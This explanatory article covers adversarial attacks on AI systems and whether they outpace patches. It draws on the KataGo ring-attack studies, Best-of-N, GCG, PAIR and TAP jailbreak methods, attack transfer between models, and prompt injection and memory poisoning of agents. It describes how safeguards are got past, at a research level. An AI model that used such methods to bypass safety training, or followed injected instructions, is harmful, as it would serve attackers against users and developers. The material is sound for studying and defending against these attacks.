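# Attacks that find new weaknesses in AI systems faster than they can be patched

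## What does it mean for attacks to outpace patches?

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go better than the strongest human professionals. Kellin Pelrine, whom the Financial Times placed one level below the top amateur ranking, beat it in 14 of 15 games with a trick that another program had discovered. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reported that he played without further computer help.

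Go programs illustrate a general problem in machine learning security. A trained system can perform very well on ordinary inputs and still have weaknesses, which are sets of inputs or situations that an adversary can bring about and that make the system fail. Developers patch a system against a known attack by retraining it, adding a filter, changing a rule or restricting access. The claim that attackers find weaknesses faster than developers can patch them may be about time, cost, or whether the patching ever ends. Evidence for one version of the claim often doesn't support the others.

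### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on ordinary inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs most damaging to it. If L(x) is 1 when the system gets input x wrong and 0 when it gets it right, then the average-case error is the expected value of L(x) over inputs from ordinary use. The worst-case error is the maximum of L(x) over every input an adversary can supply, so it is 1 if the system gets even one of those inputs wrong.

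A test score estimates a system's average performance in ordinary use, because testers draw examples from that use and count the mistakes. Suppose a weakness affects one in a million ordinary inputs. A test of 10,000 inputs has about a one per cent chance of including one of them, and a single mistake would lower the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But an adversary who knows about the weakness can supply such an input every time.

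In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared a network's performance in ordinary testing with its performance under attack. One of their small networks for reading handwritten digits misread 1.64 per cent of its test images. They then searched for the smallest change to each training image that would make the network misread it. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on those images to 0 per cent. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, left accuracy at 100 per cent. Szegedy and colleagues describe the damaging inputs as rare "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits, so a larger ordinary test would have done little to expose them.

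*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that many people expected such failures to vanish once systems became capable enough. Go was a good test of this because KataGo is superhuman by a wide margin and learned by playing against copies of itself, which should have exposed mistakes that are easy to exploit (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). KataGo still had the weakness. This one case refutes the rule that great skill always brings robustness, but it leaves open how much skill helps elsewhere.

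A test made up of old attacks is also limited because its score is an average over the list, which can improve even if the worst case doesn't. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accepted that newer language models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but judged that worst-case robustness had barely improved.

### The vocabulary of attacks

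The inputs available to an attacker depend on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker wants to win at Go, knows how KataGo's network responds to any position (but not the numbers inside it), and can change only their own legal moves. The attack took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The amount matters because an attacker with unlimited computation could train a stronger Go program and win by playing better, which would not reveal a weakness in KataGo.

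Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that machine-learning researchers and network defenders mean different things by "threat model". Researchers mean an assumption, often one that keeps the mathematics tractable, while defenders mean a finding about what adversaries can do or have done. Much research on images, for example, assumes that an attacker can change each picture only slightly, but in practice someone with permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it.

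An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda and an altered copy. The two differ so little that they look the same to a person, but a classifier that labels the original correctly mislabels the copy.

An adversarial policy is a strategy trained to make one particular opponent fail. Wang and colleagues trained a Go-playing adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to ordinary human amateurs, who would themselves lose to KataGo. A player that was simply better at Go would have beaten the amateurs too, so the researchers could tell that their program was exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

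Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, face two further kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a book club's assistant might have orders never to reveal how a detective novel ends, and a member might learn the murderer's name by disguising the question. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes jailbreaks in general as a transformation T that turns a forbidden request P into a disguised one, T(P). The attack succeeds if the model's answer to T(P) fulfils the purpose of P. Somebody has to judge whether it does, and Rando and colleagues note that "harmful" content has no formal definition, so a published success rate depends partly on the judge.

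In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For instance, a user asks for a summary of a web page about bread, and the summary recommends a particular bakery because the attacker hid an instruction to do so on the page. The user is the victim here, not the attacker as in the book club example.

The club could patch the problem by retraining the assistant on disguised questions, filtering murderers' names out of its answers, or letting it discuss only books that a member has finished. The last would work best, but it would also prevent many harmless conversations.

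Attacks on machine learning systems predate chat assistants, and Rando and colleagues trace them back to work on spam filters in 2004. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) evaded several widely used classifiers by following gradients, the slopes that show which small change to an input moves the output most. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples", also in 2013, and in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used such examples to train models as well as attack them. Researchers then turned to agents that act. Early adversarial policies beat opponents of less than human skill in simulated robotics, and Wang and colleagues applied the method to superhuman Go systems in 2022. The field has since moved largely to language models,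 where an attacker can write any text and is not restricted to small changes in pixels.

### Software bugs and learned failures

The word "patch" comes from ordinary software. Suppose a library's program charges late readers for one day too many in leap years. A programmer can trace the error to the line that counts days, rewrite it, and work out how the new line handles every date. Spring and colleagues call this a fix because it removes the vulnerable code. They use "mitigation" for a measure that leaves the code in place but reduces the harm, such as filtering inputs.

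A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical parameters, not from lines of code that a developer can correct individually. Training adjusts these parameters step by step, usually by gradient descent, to reduce errors on examples. The parameters behind a failure generally also contribute to things the network does well, so a developer cannot delete the failure and keep the rest. The developer can instead train the network on examples of the failure, but this changes many parameters at once, and only further testing shows which inputs the network now handles correctly and which it newly gets wrong.

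In 2020, Spring and colleagues examined this difference by asking how machine-learning flaws would fit into the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities, which gives separate entries to flaws that developers can fix independently. Their test case was a notice from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which said that an attacker could make any classifier trained by gradient descent misclassify. They compared this flaw with the rounding errors of computer arithmetic. Programmers know safe ways to handle rounding errors, so each program that fails to use them has its own bug and gets its own entry. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure method for gradient descent, so under the register's rules a single entry would cover every system trained that way. Some of their colleagues thought the notice described a category of vulnerability and should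 not be listed as an individual flaw. In 2025, Rando and colleagues still described even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to images, as largely unsolved.

The contrast has exceptions. Some software flaws lie in a shared algorithm, so rewriting a single program doesn't remove them, and some learned failures can be fixed with a line of code. For example, the first trick that Wang and colleagues discovered got KataGo to pass its turn too early, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it. But in July 2023, Gleave and colleagues reported that neither they nor KataGo's lead developer had found a fix for the trick that Pelrine used, which relies on KataGo misjudging large ring-shaped groups of stones.

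### Three claims in one phrase

"Faster than it can be patched" may mean that finding a weakness takes less time than fixing it, that finding it costs less than fixing it, or that each fix leaves further weaknesses, so the work never ends. To see how these meanings differ, suppose a post office has a machine that reads handwritten postcodes, and pranksters look for small pen marks that make the machine misread a postcode. The table gives three versions of this invented case.

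| Who searches | To find one mark | To patch it | Marks still to find | Claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hired crowd | 1 day, $20,000 | 14 days, $500 | None after the third patch | Time only |
| A patient student | 1 year, $100 | 1 day, $10,000 | None after the first patch | Cost only |
| A small firm | 1 month, $10,000 | 1 hour, $50 | Always another | No end only |

In the first version, letters go astray for six weeks if the marks come one after another, and then the trouble ends. In the second, the post office spends a hundred times what the student spent, but only once. In the third, the post office never finishes the job, but the work takes only an hour a month. A defender is in serious difficulty when all three claims are true at once.

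To test whether attacks are found faster than they are patched, someone would have to measure how long a search against the current version takes to produce a working attack, and how long the developer takes, after learning of that attack, to get a patch running everywhere. Any delay between the attack's discovery and the developer learning of it also counts, because nobody is patching a weakness that its finder keeps secret. Outsiders can seldom measure how long patching takes. Rando and colleagues write that developers of commercial language models often patch as soon as a new attack becomes known, but often do not announce the change.

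Comparing the burdens of attack and defence requires a common unit, such as money or computation, and an honest count on both sides. The attacker's total has to include failed searches, and the defender's has to include harmless requests that the patch blocks and any skill that the system loses. The figure of 14 per cent for the Go attack compares the resources used to find the weakness with those used to build KataGo, so it doesn't show whether finding the weakness takes less than patching it. Xu and colleagues offer a general reason to expect attack to be easier, which is that an attacker needs only one path past the safeguards, while the defender has to guard a broad and changing range of them. Their survey lists 34 jailbreak methods and 20 defences, but those counts reflect how researchers spend their time and don't measure the burden of a typical defence.

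Testing the claim that patching never ends requires repeated rounds. In each round, a tester patches the system, searches for a new attack on the patched version, and records whether the search succeeds and how many resources it takes. No finite number of rounds can prove that there will always be another weakness, but if the search came to require more resources than any plausible attacker has, the claim would be false for practical purposes. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds of this kind on KataGo, and a newly trained opponent still beat the final version.

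Their result also shows why it is hard to count weaknesses. Every attacker in the nine rounds exploited a ring-shaped group, with variations that look slight to a human player. The attacks could be counted as a new weakness after each patch, or as one original weakness that no patch ever removed. New flaws are common in ordinary software too. The CVE list held about 140,000 entries by August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues. But a programmer who has rewritten the faulty line in the library's program does not expect the same overcharge to return the following week on a slightly different date. With a trained model, a tester has to check close variants of a patched attack before counting that weakness as fixed.

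## How do attackers find weaknesses in a trained model?

A tester who checks for variants of a patched attack and an attacker who wants a first weakness are both running a search. Most published methods fit a single formula. Let f be the model, x an ordinary input, y the correct answer for it, and d a change to the input. A loss function L turns the model's output into a number that grows as the output moves away from y. The attacker's problem is then to

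maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every permitted d,

where the threat model determines which changes count as permitted. Training is nearly the same problem in reverse. It makes L small by adjusting the parameters, while an attacker makes L large by adjusting the input, often with the same software.

The formula is looser for language models, because x + d can be any text the attacker writes. A forbidden request also has no single correct answer, so the attacker scores how close the model comes to complying, using a measure such as the probability it assigns to a compliant opening or a judge's rating of the finished reply. The methods differ mainly in how much the attacker learns from each try. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute which small change would help most, but one with only a chat window sees just a reply or a refusal.

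### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a program sorts pictures of cats and dogs by a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel and each wᵢ is a learned weight. A positive score means cat and a negative score means dog. An attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, they add e to every pixel with a positive weight and subtract e from every pixel with a negative weight. The change to pixel i raises the score by e|wᵢ|, so the total rise is e times the sum of the absolute weights.

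For example, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and e is 0.01, a change that a person would hardly notice. Changing one pixel can move the score by only 0.001, but changing all 10,000 can raise it by 10. That is enough to move a picture of a dog from a score of −4 to 6, so the model labels it a cat. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.1 (0.001 times the square root of 10,000), a hundredth as much.

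Over short distances, many neural networks behave almost linearly, with the gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this in 2014 as an explanation for adversarial examples. It fits the result of Szegedy and colleagues, whose network withstood random noise but failed on smaller, deliberately chosen changes. The example also suggests why large inputs are hard to protect. If e and the typical weight stay the same, the effect of a chosen change grows in proportion to n, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of n. Tests with random noise therefore become less informative as inputs get bigger.

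### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack on images, repeats the linear calculation many times. Each time, the attacker's program computes how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. (This is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) If any pixel has changed by more than the limit e, the program then pulls it back to that limit, which is the "projection". If e is 0.03 and each step is 0.01, a pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after three steps, while others may reverse direction as the gradient changes.

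Each step takes one pass through the network to get the output and one pass back to get the gradient, so a few dozen steps take little computation. The program also needs the network's parameters, which are harder to get. An attacker who sees only the output scores can estimate the gradient by altering one pixel at a time, but for a picture of 10,000 pixels that takes about 10,000 queries per step.

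Gradient search can stop at a local maximum that depends on where it starts, so attackers often run it again from several random starting points. A successful run proves that a weakness exists, but one may also exist when a run fails, since more steps or a different search might find it.

A language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The smallest possible change to its input is to swap one token for another, whereas a pixel in an image can be made slightly brighter. In 2023, Zou and colleagues got around this with a method called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Their program adds a run of tokens to a forbidden request and computes a gradient at each position, which gives a rough estimate of how much each possible swap would raise the probability of a compliant answer. The estimate is rough because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes,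 and a token swap is a larger one. The program therefore tries a batch of promising swaps on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats the process.

A suffix found in one search can work on many requests. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed a suffix of this kind on 25 harmful requests and tested it on a separate set. But GCG needs the model's parameters, and it uses far more computation than an image attack because every step runs a large model on a batch of candidates. Of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu and colleagues compare, only six need full access to the target's internals. The other 28 work through the ordinary interface, though three of them also use a second model as a stand-in for the target.

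### Trying again at random

Best-of-N jailbreaking is about the simplest search method there is. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program that made random, superficial changes to the text of a harmful request, sent the result to the target model, and had a second model judge the reply. The program stopped at the first success or after N attempts. It didn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, and it needed only the access an ordinary customer has.

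They tried this on 159 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked, checking apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in plain form. It complied with 41 per cent when they made up to 100 attempts per request, and 78 per cent with up to 10,000. On GPT-4o, an attack with 100 attempts cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

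With 500 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, randomly varied requests succeeded 24 per cent of the time, about 3.5 times the rate for repeating the same request.

Success rose with the number of attempts along a regular curve,

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate on a scale from 0 to 1, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants for each model. When success is high, −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR, the share of requests that still hold out, and b sets how fast that share shrinks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, fitted the curve to these results and got a = 3.436 and b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−0.312), or 0.49, which roughly halves it.

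| Attempts per request | −log(ASR) on the fitted curve | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 82% |
| 100,000 | 0.09 | 91% |

The measured rates of 41 and 78 per cent lie slightly below the curve, and the last row is an extrapolation. An attacker gains a great deal from the first hundred attempts on this model, but then needs ten times as many attempts to halve the share of requests that still fail. Because the pattern is regular, Hughes and colleagues could use the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final success rate, after up to 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

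The average success rate rises surprisingly slowly with more attempts, given that the chance of failing on any single request falls exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1, a hundred attempts almost never all fail. At p = 0.0001, a hundred attempts all fail 99 per cent of the time, and even 10,000 attempts all fail 37 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the average rises slowly because it mixes easy requests, which succeed almost at once, with a long tail of very hard ones, which keep it from reaching 100 per cent. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p across requests is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, has no such tail. Every request succeeded against it within the budget,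 and its average success rate rose faster than any power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that b is not constant even for the other models. Biroli models the difficulty of requests as roughly log-normal, a distribution with fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs. The exponent therefore rises slowly as N grows, so a curve with a fixed exponent underestimates what a very persistent attacker can achieve. Biroli's model was fitted to at most 100 variations per request and predicted success rates at 10,000.

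The evidence comes from open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal encoding of the prompt, which a customer of a closed product cannot do. But the 2024 data support the same conclusion, since Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. The power law fits the range they measured well but is a poor guide far beyond it.

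All of these curves also assume that the N attempts differ. If an attacker sends the same prompt N times to a model that always gives the same answer, the repeats add nothing to the first attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses by N. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

Successful variations are unreliable, however. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful text prompts again, the prompts worked only about 30 per cent of the time. They also found no pattern linking the successful changes to the content of the requests. A developer who blocks the exact text of one successful prompt therefore does almost nothing to hinder the next search.

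### Attackers that learn from failure

Reinforcement learning uses the failed attempts that Best-of-N discards. The attacker builds a second program, lets it act against the target many times, and rewards it whenever the target fails. Training adjusts the program's parameters to make the actions that came before a reward more likely. Wang and colleagues trained their Go adversary this way. When the target is a language model, the second program is usually another language model that writes prompts.

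This approach needs only the target's replies and a way to score them, but it can need a great many replies. It also stalls if the target resists every early attack, because the attacking program then earns no rewards to learn from. One remedy is to reward partial progress. TROJail, a method described in the survey *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), rewards the steps of a conversation as well as its outcome. Most of the effort comes before the first real attack, since the trained program can write new prompts easily.

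A language model can also improve an attack without further training. The attacker gives the model a goal, and the model writes a prompt for the target. If the target refuses, the attacker shows the model the refusal, and the model revises the prompt. PAIR, which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs this loop. Their paper's title gives a figure of twenty queries, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in Best-of-N. TAP, another method from 2023, explores several revisions at once as branches of a tree and drops the least promising. The attacker needs a chat interface and pays to use two models.

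*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) applied such methods to recent Anthropic models. Most successes came early. Against two of the models, the first step of TAP produced just over half of its successes, and by the third step further revision added much less. Attackers who revise their prompts therefore also get diminishing returns after a few steps.

People were finding jailbreaks by hand before most of these programs existed, with tricks as simple as asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A person needs only a chat window and time, and can draw on knowledge that a blind search lacks, such as what the product is for and which excuse would be plausible. Xu and colleagues compare 34 methods, eight of which start from a manipulative strategy that a person designed and that a program often adapts to new requests. They found that such methods tend to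 reuse fixed patterns, which makes them easier to detect.

Attackers can combine these methods, and the combination may be much stronger than any one method alone. Hughes and colleagues added Best-of-N's random changes to an older jailbreak, a long opening passage that on its own worked on 6.3 per cent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The combination took 274 attempts per request to reach a 74 per cent success rate, while Best-of-N alone took about 6,000. A developer who judges the older jailbreak by its own success rate will underestimate how useful it is to an attacker.

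### How well attacks carry over to other models

An attacker who can't get a target model's parameters can search for an attack on a model whose parameters they do have, then try it on the target. If it works, the attack has transferred. This lets attackers use gradient methods against closed products, and the most compute-intensive part of the search happens where the product's operator can't see it. Attacks can transfer between models of different sizes and families. In one example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a prompt developed against a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one from a different family with 125 million.

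Gupta and colleagues explain transfer with two networks that compute the same function using different internal representations. The first network is f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input, a list of H numbers, and w holds the weights that turn them into a score. The second has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for an invertible matrix Q. The matrices cancel when the score is computed, so both networks give the same score for every input, and any change to the input harms both equally.

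A change made directly to the internal numbers behaves differently. In the first network, the most damaging change of limited overall size points along w, but in the second, the most damaging direction is generally different. If Q is a random rotation, the same change has an effect on the second network that is on average only about √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, or 1.2 per cent for H = 4,096, and is as likely to help the network as to harm it.

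Models trained separately on similar data often learn similar, though not identical, functions. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related explanation that Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019 for why attacks transfer between models. Different models tend to learn the same "non-robust features", which are patterns that help predict the right answer but that an attacker can alter with a small change. A change that fakes one of these patterns for one model will therefore often fake it for another.

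Gupta and colleagues tested their account on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used in the search, while changes to the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. They also developed text suffixes against pairs of models that handle both images and text, and tried each suffix on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request to one model and on none to another. Suffixes showed some sign of transferring better between models built on the same language model.

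In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for ways to predict such differences. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. They then compared all 380 pairings of a source model with a target model. Prompts that worked strongly on the source were more likely to work on the target, especially if the two models represented text in similar ways. The researchers measured this similarity by giving both models 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the same prompts were close together in both models' representations. Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was strong between some dissimilar ones, so being unlike other models does not guarantee safety.

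An attacker can also make a source model more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues trained a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests, and attacks developed on the source model then transferred better. The target's operator can't prevent this by refusing harmful requests, because the training uses only harmless ones.

Even so, attacks that work on one model don't reliably transfer to others. Angell and colleagues call transfer highly inconsistent and unpredictable, particularly against models with heavy safety training, and Mia and colleagues list limited transfer to strongly aligned models among the common weaknesses of published attacks. A low transfer rate can still be useful to an attacker who has many candidate prompts. If each of 20 prompts had an independent 10 per cent chance of transferring, at least one would work 88 per cent of the time. In practice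 the chances are not independent, because prompts from the same search tend to fail together. Some requests are also hard on all models. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by the number of attempts each one took, and for most pairs of models the rankings had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Which methods matter against recent systems

Mia and colleagues write that modern models often refuse blunt harmful requests more effectively than earlier ones did, but that automated attacks still get through. Their experiments used two small open-weight models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how the largest commercial systems compare.

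Strings found by gradient search have become less of a direct threat to closed products. Attackers can't compute gradients on a closed model, so they have to rely on attacks that transfer from other models, and prompts in ordinary language seem to transfer better. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that prompts PAIR wrote against the open model Vicuna transferred more readily than GCG's strings to every model tested except GPT-3.5. It attributes this to PAIR's prompts working through their meaning, which lets them exploit weaknesses that models share because their training data is similar. Gradient search remains important against open-weight models, where anyone can compute the gradient. AI agents have also begun to design new attack algorithms.

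Natural-language prompts also worked well in the 2026 study of Anthropic's models. The most effective attack on the newest model reworded requests persuasively and did not revise them after a refusal, so it also needed the least computing of any attack in the study. This weakens the argument that only attackers with large computing resources threaten strong models. It is less clear how well Best-of-N would work today, because its published success rates are for 2024 models and an operator who watches for thousands of near-identical requests has a good chance of noticing it. Random variation is probably more useful now as an addition to other attacks than on its own.

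Attacks that use images have shifted in a similar way. Earlier researchers tried to jailbreak models with small, calculated changes to pixels. Gupta and colleagues report that two independent teams could not get such attacks to transfer between models that read both images and text. Hughes and colleagues instead put the harmful request into a picture as visible writing and randomly varied its font, colour and position. With 7,200 attempts per request, the method succeeded on 56 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 87 per cent for ordinary text.

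AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with tools, have enlarged the set of permitted changes d. An attacker may be able to alter a web page that the agent reads, the output of a tool, a message from another agent, or a note in the agent's memory. Mia and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA that uses ordinary queries to plant text in an agent's memory, where it has no effect until the agent retrieves it for a later task. The attacker's measure of success also changes, because the aim may be to make the agent take an action rather than give a forbidden answer. Mia and colleagues found in their experiments that planning, memory and tool use could remain unsafe even when a defence successfully filtered the final reply.

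## What happened when researchers patched a superhuman Go program?

The most detailed controlled record of attacks and patches comes from KataGo. Its developer publishes successive versions of its network, so researchers could attack one version, wait for a patch, and attack the next. Attackers and defenders also used the same kind of training, so we can fairly compare the amount of computing each side needed.

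### The rules and the program

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the empty points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points and the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then scores their own stones plus the empty areas that only their stones surround.

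A cyclic group is a ring of stones with enemy stones both inside and outside it. It follows the same rules as any other group, and amateurs easily learn to see when one is in danger.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and estimates who will win. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each step, it follows the tree to a position it hasn't examined, evaluates that position with the network, and adds it to the tree. Each addition counts as one visit. At one visit per move, KataGo plays directly from its network, at about the level of a weak professional. Depending on the version, it becomes superhuman at around 64 to 128 visits per move.

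At each of KataGo's turns in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + αP(c)√(S − 1)/(1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions already examined after c, and P(c) is the network's probability for c. S is the number of positions in the tree from this point on, S(c) is the number after c, and α is a constant. Suppose α is 1 and S is 101. A move with V(c) = 0.6, P(c) = 0.5 and S(c) = 80 scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/81, or 0.66. A move with V(c) = 0.5, P(c) = 0.1 and S(c) = 4 scores 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.70. The search therefore examines the second move next, although its average estimate so far is lower.

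More search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but only if it reaches positions the network evaluates correctly. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, sequences of moves that lead to its capture score well until the search gets close to the capture, which may be many moves away.

### Training an attacker against a frozen program

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a copy of KataGo whose parameters never changed. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

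The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random parameters, so at first it would have lost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network, they gradually raised KataGo's search from one visit per move to 131,072.

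Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, and KataGo passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the stray stones still on the board. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go, those stones prevented KataGo from scoring the empty area around them, so the adversary won with its corner. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip, or 0.13 per cent of the computation they estimated was used to train KataGo.

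Some critics objected to this attack because KataGo had won by the human convention, in which players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. They suspected that KataGo passed because its training or settings had led it to follow that convention. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional human-style features, that the network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set.

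The reply is convincing about the settings, since KataGo did lose under the rules it had trained on. But the attack was still minor, because KataGo could defeat it with a little search. The adversary's win rate with its usual search fell to 15 per cent when KataGo used 8 visits per move. A version that needed more compute did better at 8 visits but stopped working by 32.

The researchers patched the weakness with a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played ordinary games almost as well as before. But the rule created a new weakness in standoffs called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, but the patched version had to play a stone, which would let its opponent win by 25.5. Another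 adversary learned to beat the patched program by setting up these standoffs.

### The ring attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated their search against the patched program and found the ring attack. The adversary places a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but misses many chances to do so. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

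At 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched program and 97.3 per cent against the original, so the patch did not cause this weakness. The scoring objection doesn't apply either, because captured stones leave the board under any scoring rules.

Extra search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. In 50-game tests, the adversary won 82 per cent of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72 per cent when it used ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

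The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 GPU-days, and their figure of 14 per cent is the ratio of the two. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the ratio to 10 per cent. Less training would have worked almost as well, since a version of the adversary with about half as much already won 94 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

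The attack also worked, though much less often, on two other strong Go programs that the adversary had never played. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves in these games, so it had a wrong model of its opponent.

People could adapt better. Pelrine, who co-wrote both studies, learned the method from game records. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and also beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

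### KataGo's own patches

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, began training it on the weakness. He started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from hand-made positions with a ring attack already under way. As online players found new variations, he added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked well against the known attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

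But training existing adversaries further against the patched networks produced new ring attacks. Wang and colleagues attacked the May 2023 network, and Tseng and colleagues attacked two later ones. The table gives the additional training for each new adversary.

| KataGo network | Additional training for the attack | Attack's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with much more search |
|---|---|---|---|
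| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Luck and method probably explain much of why KataGo seems to become easier to attack in these figures. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network also beat the December 2023 network in 35 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 per cent for the adversary trained against the December network itself. The December network had therefore already been open to a better attack. Tseng and colleagues think their earlier adversary learned slowly because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack and trained against a long series of KataGo versions.

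The compute figure in the last row is low partly because the attack was built from adversaries that had already been trained. Including their training, the attack on the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days, or 9 per cent of the compute used to train that network. An attacker starting from nothing might have needed something closer to that total.

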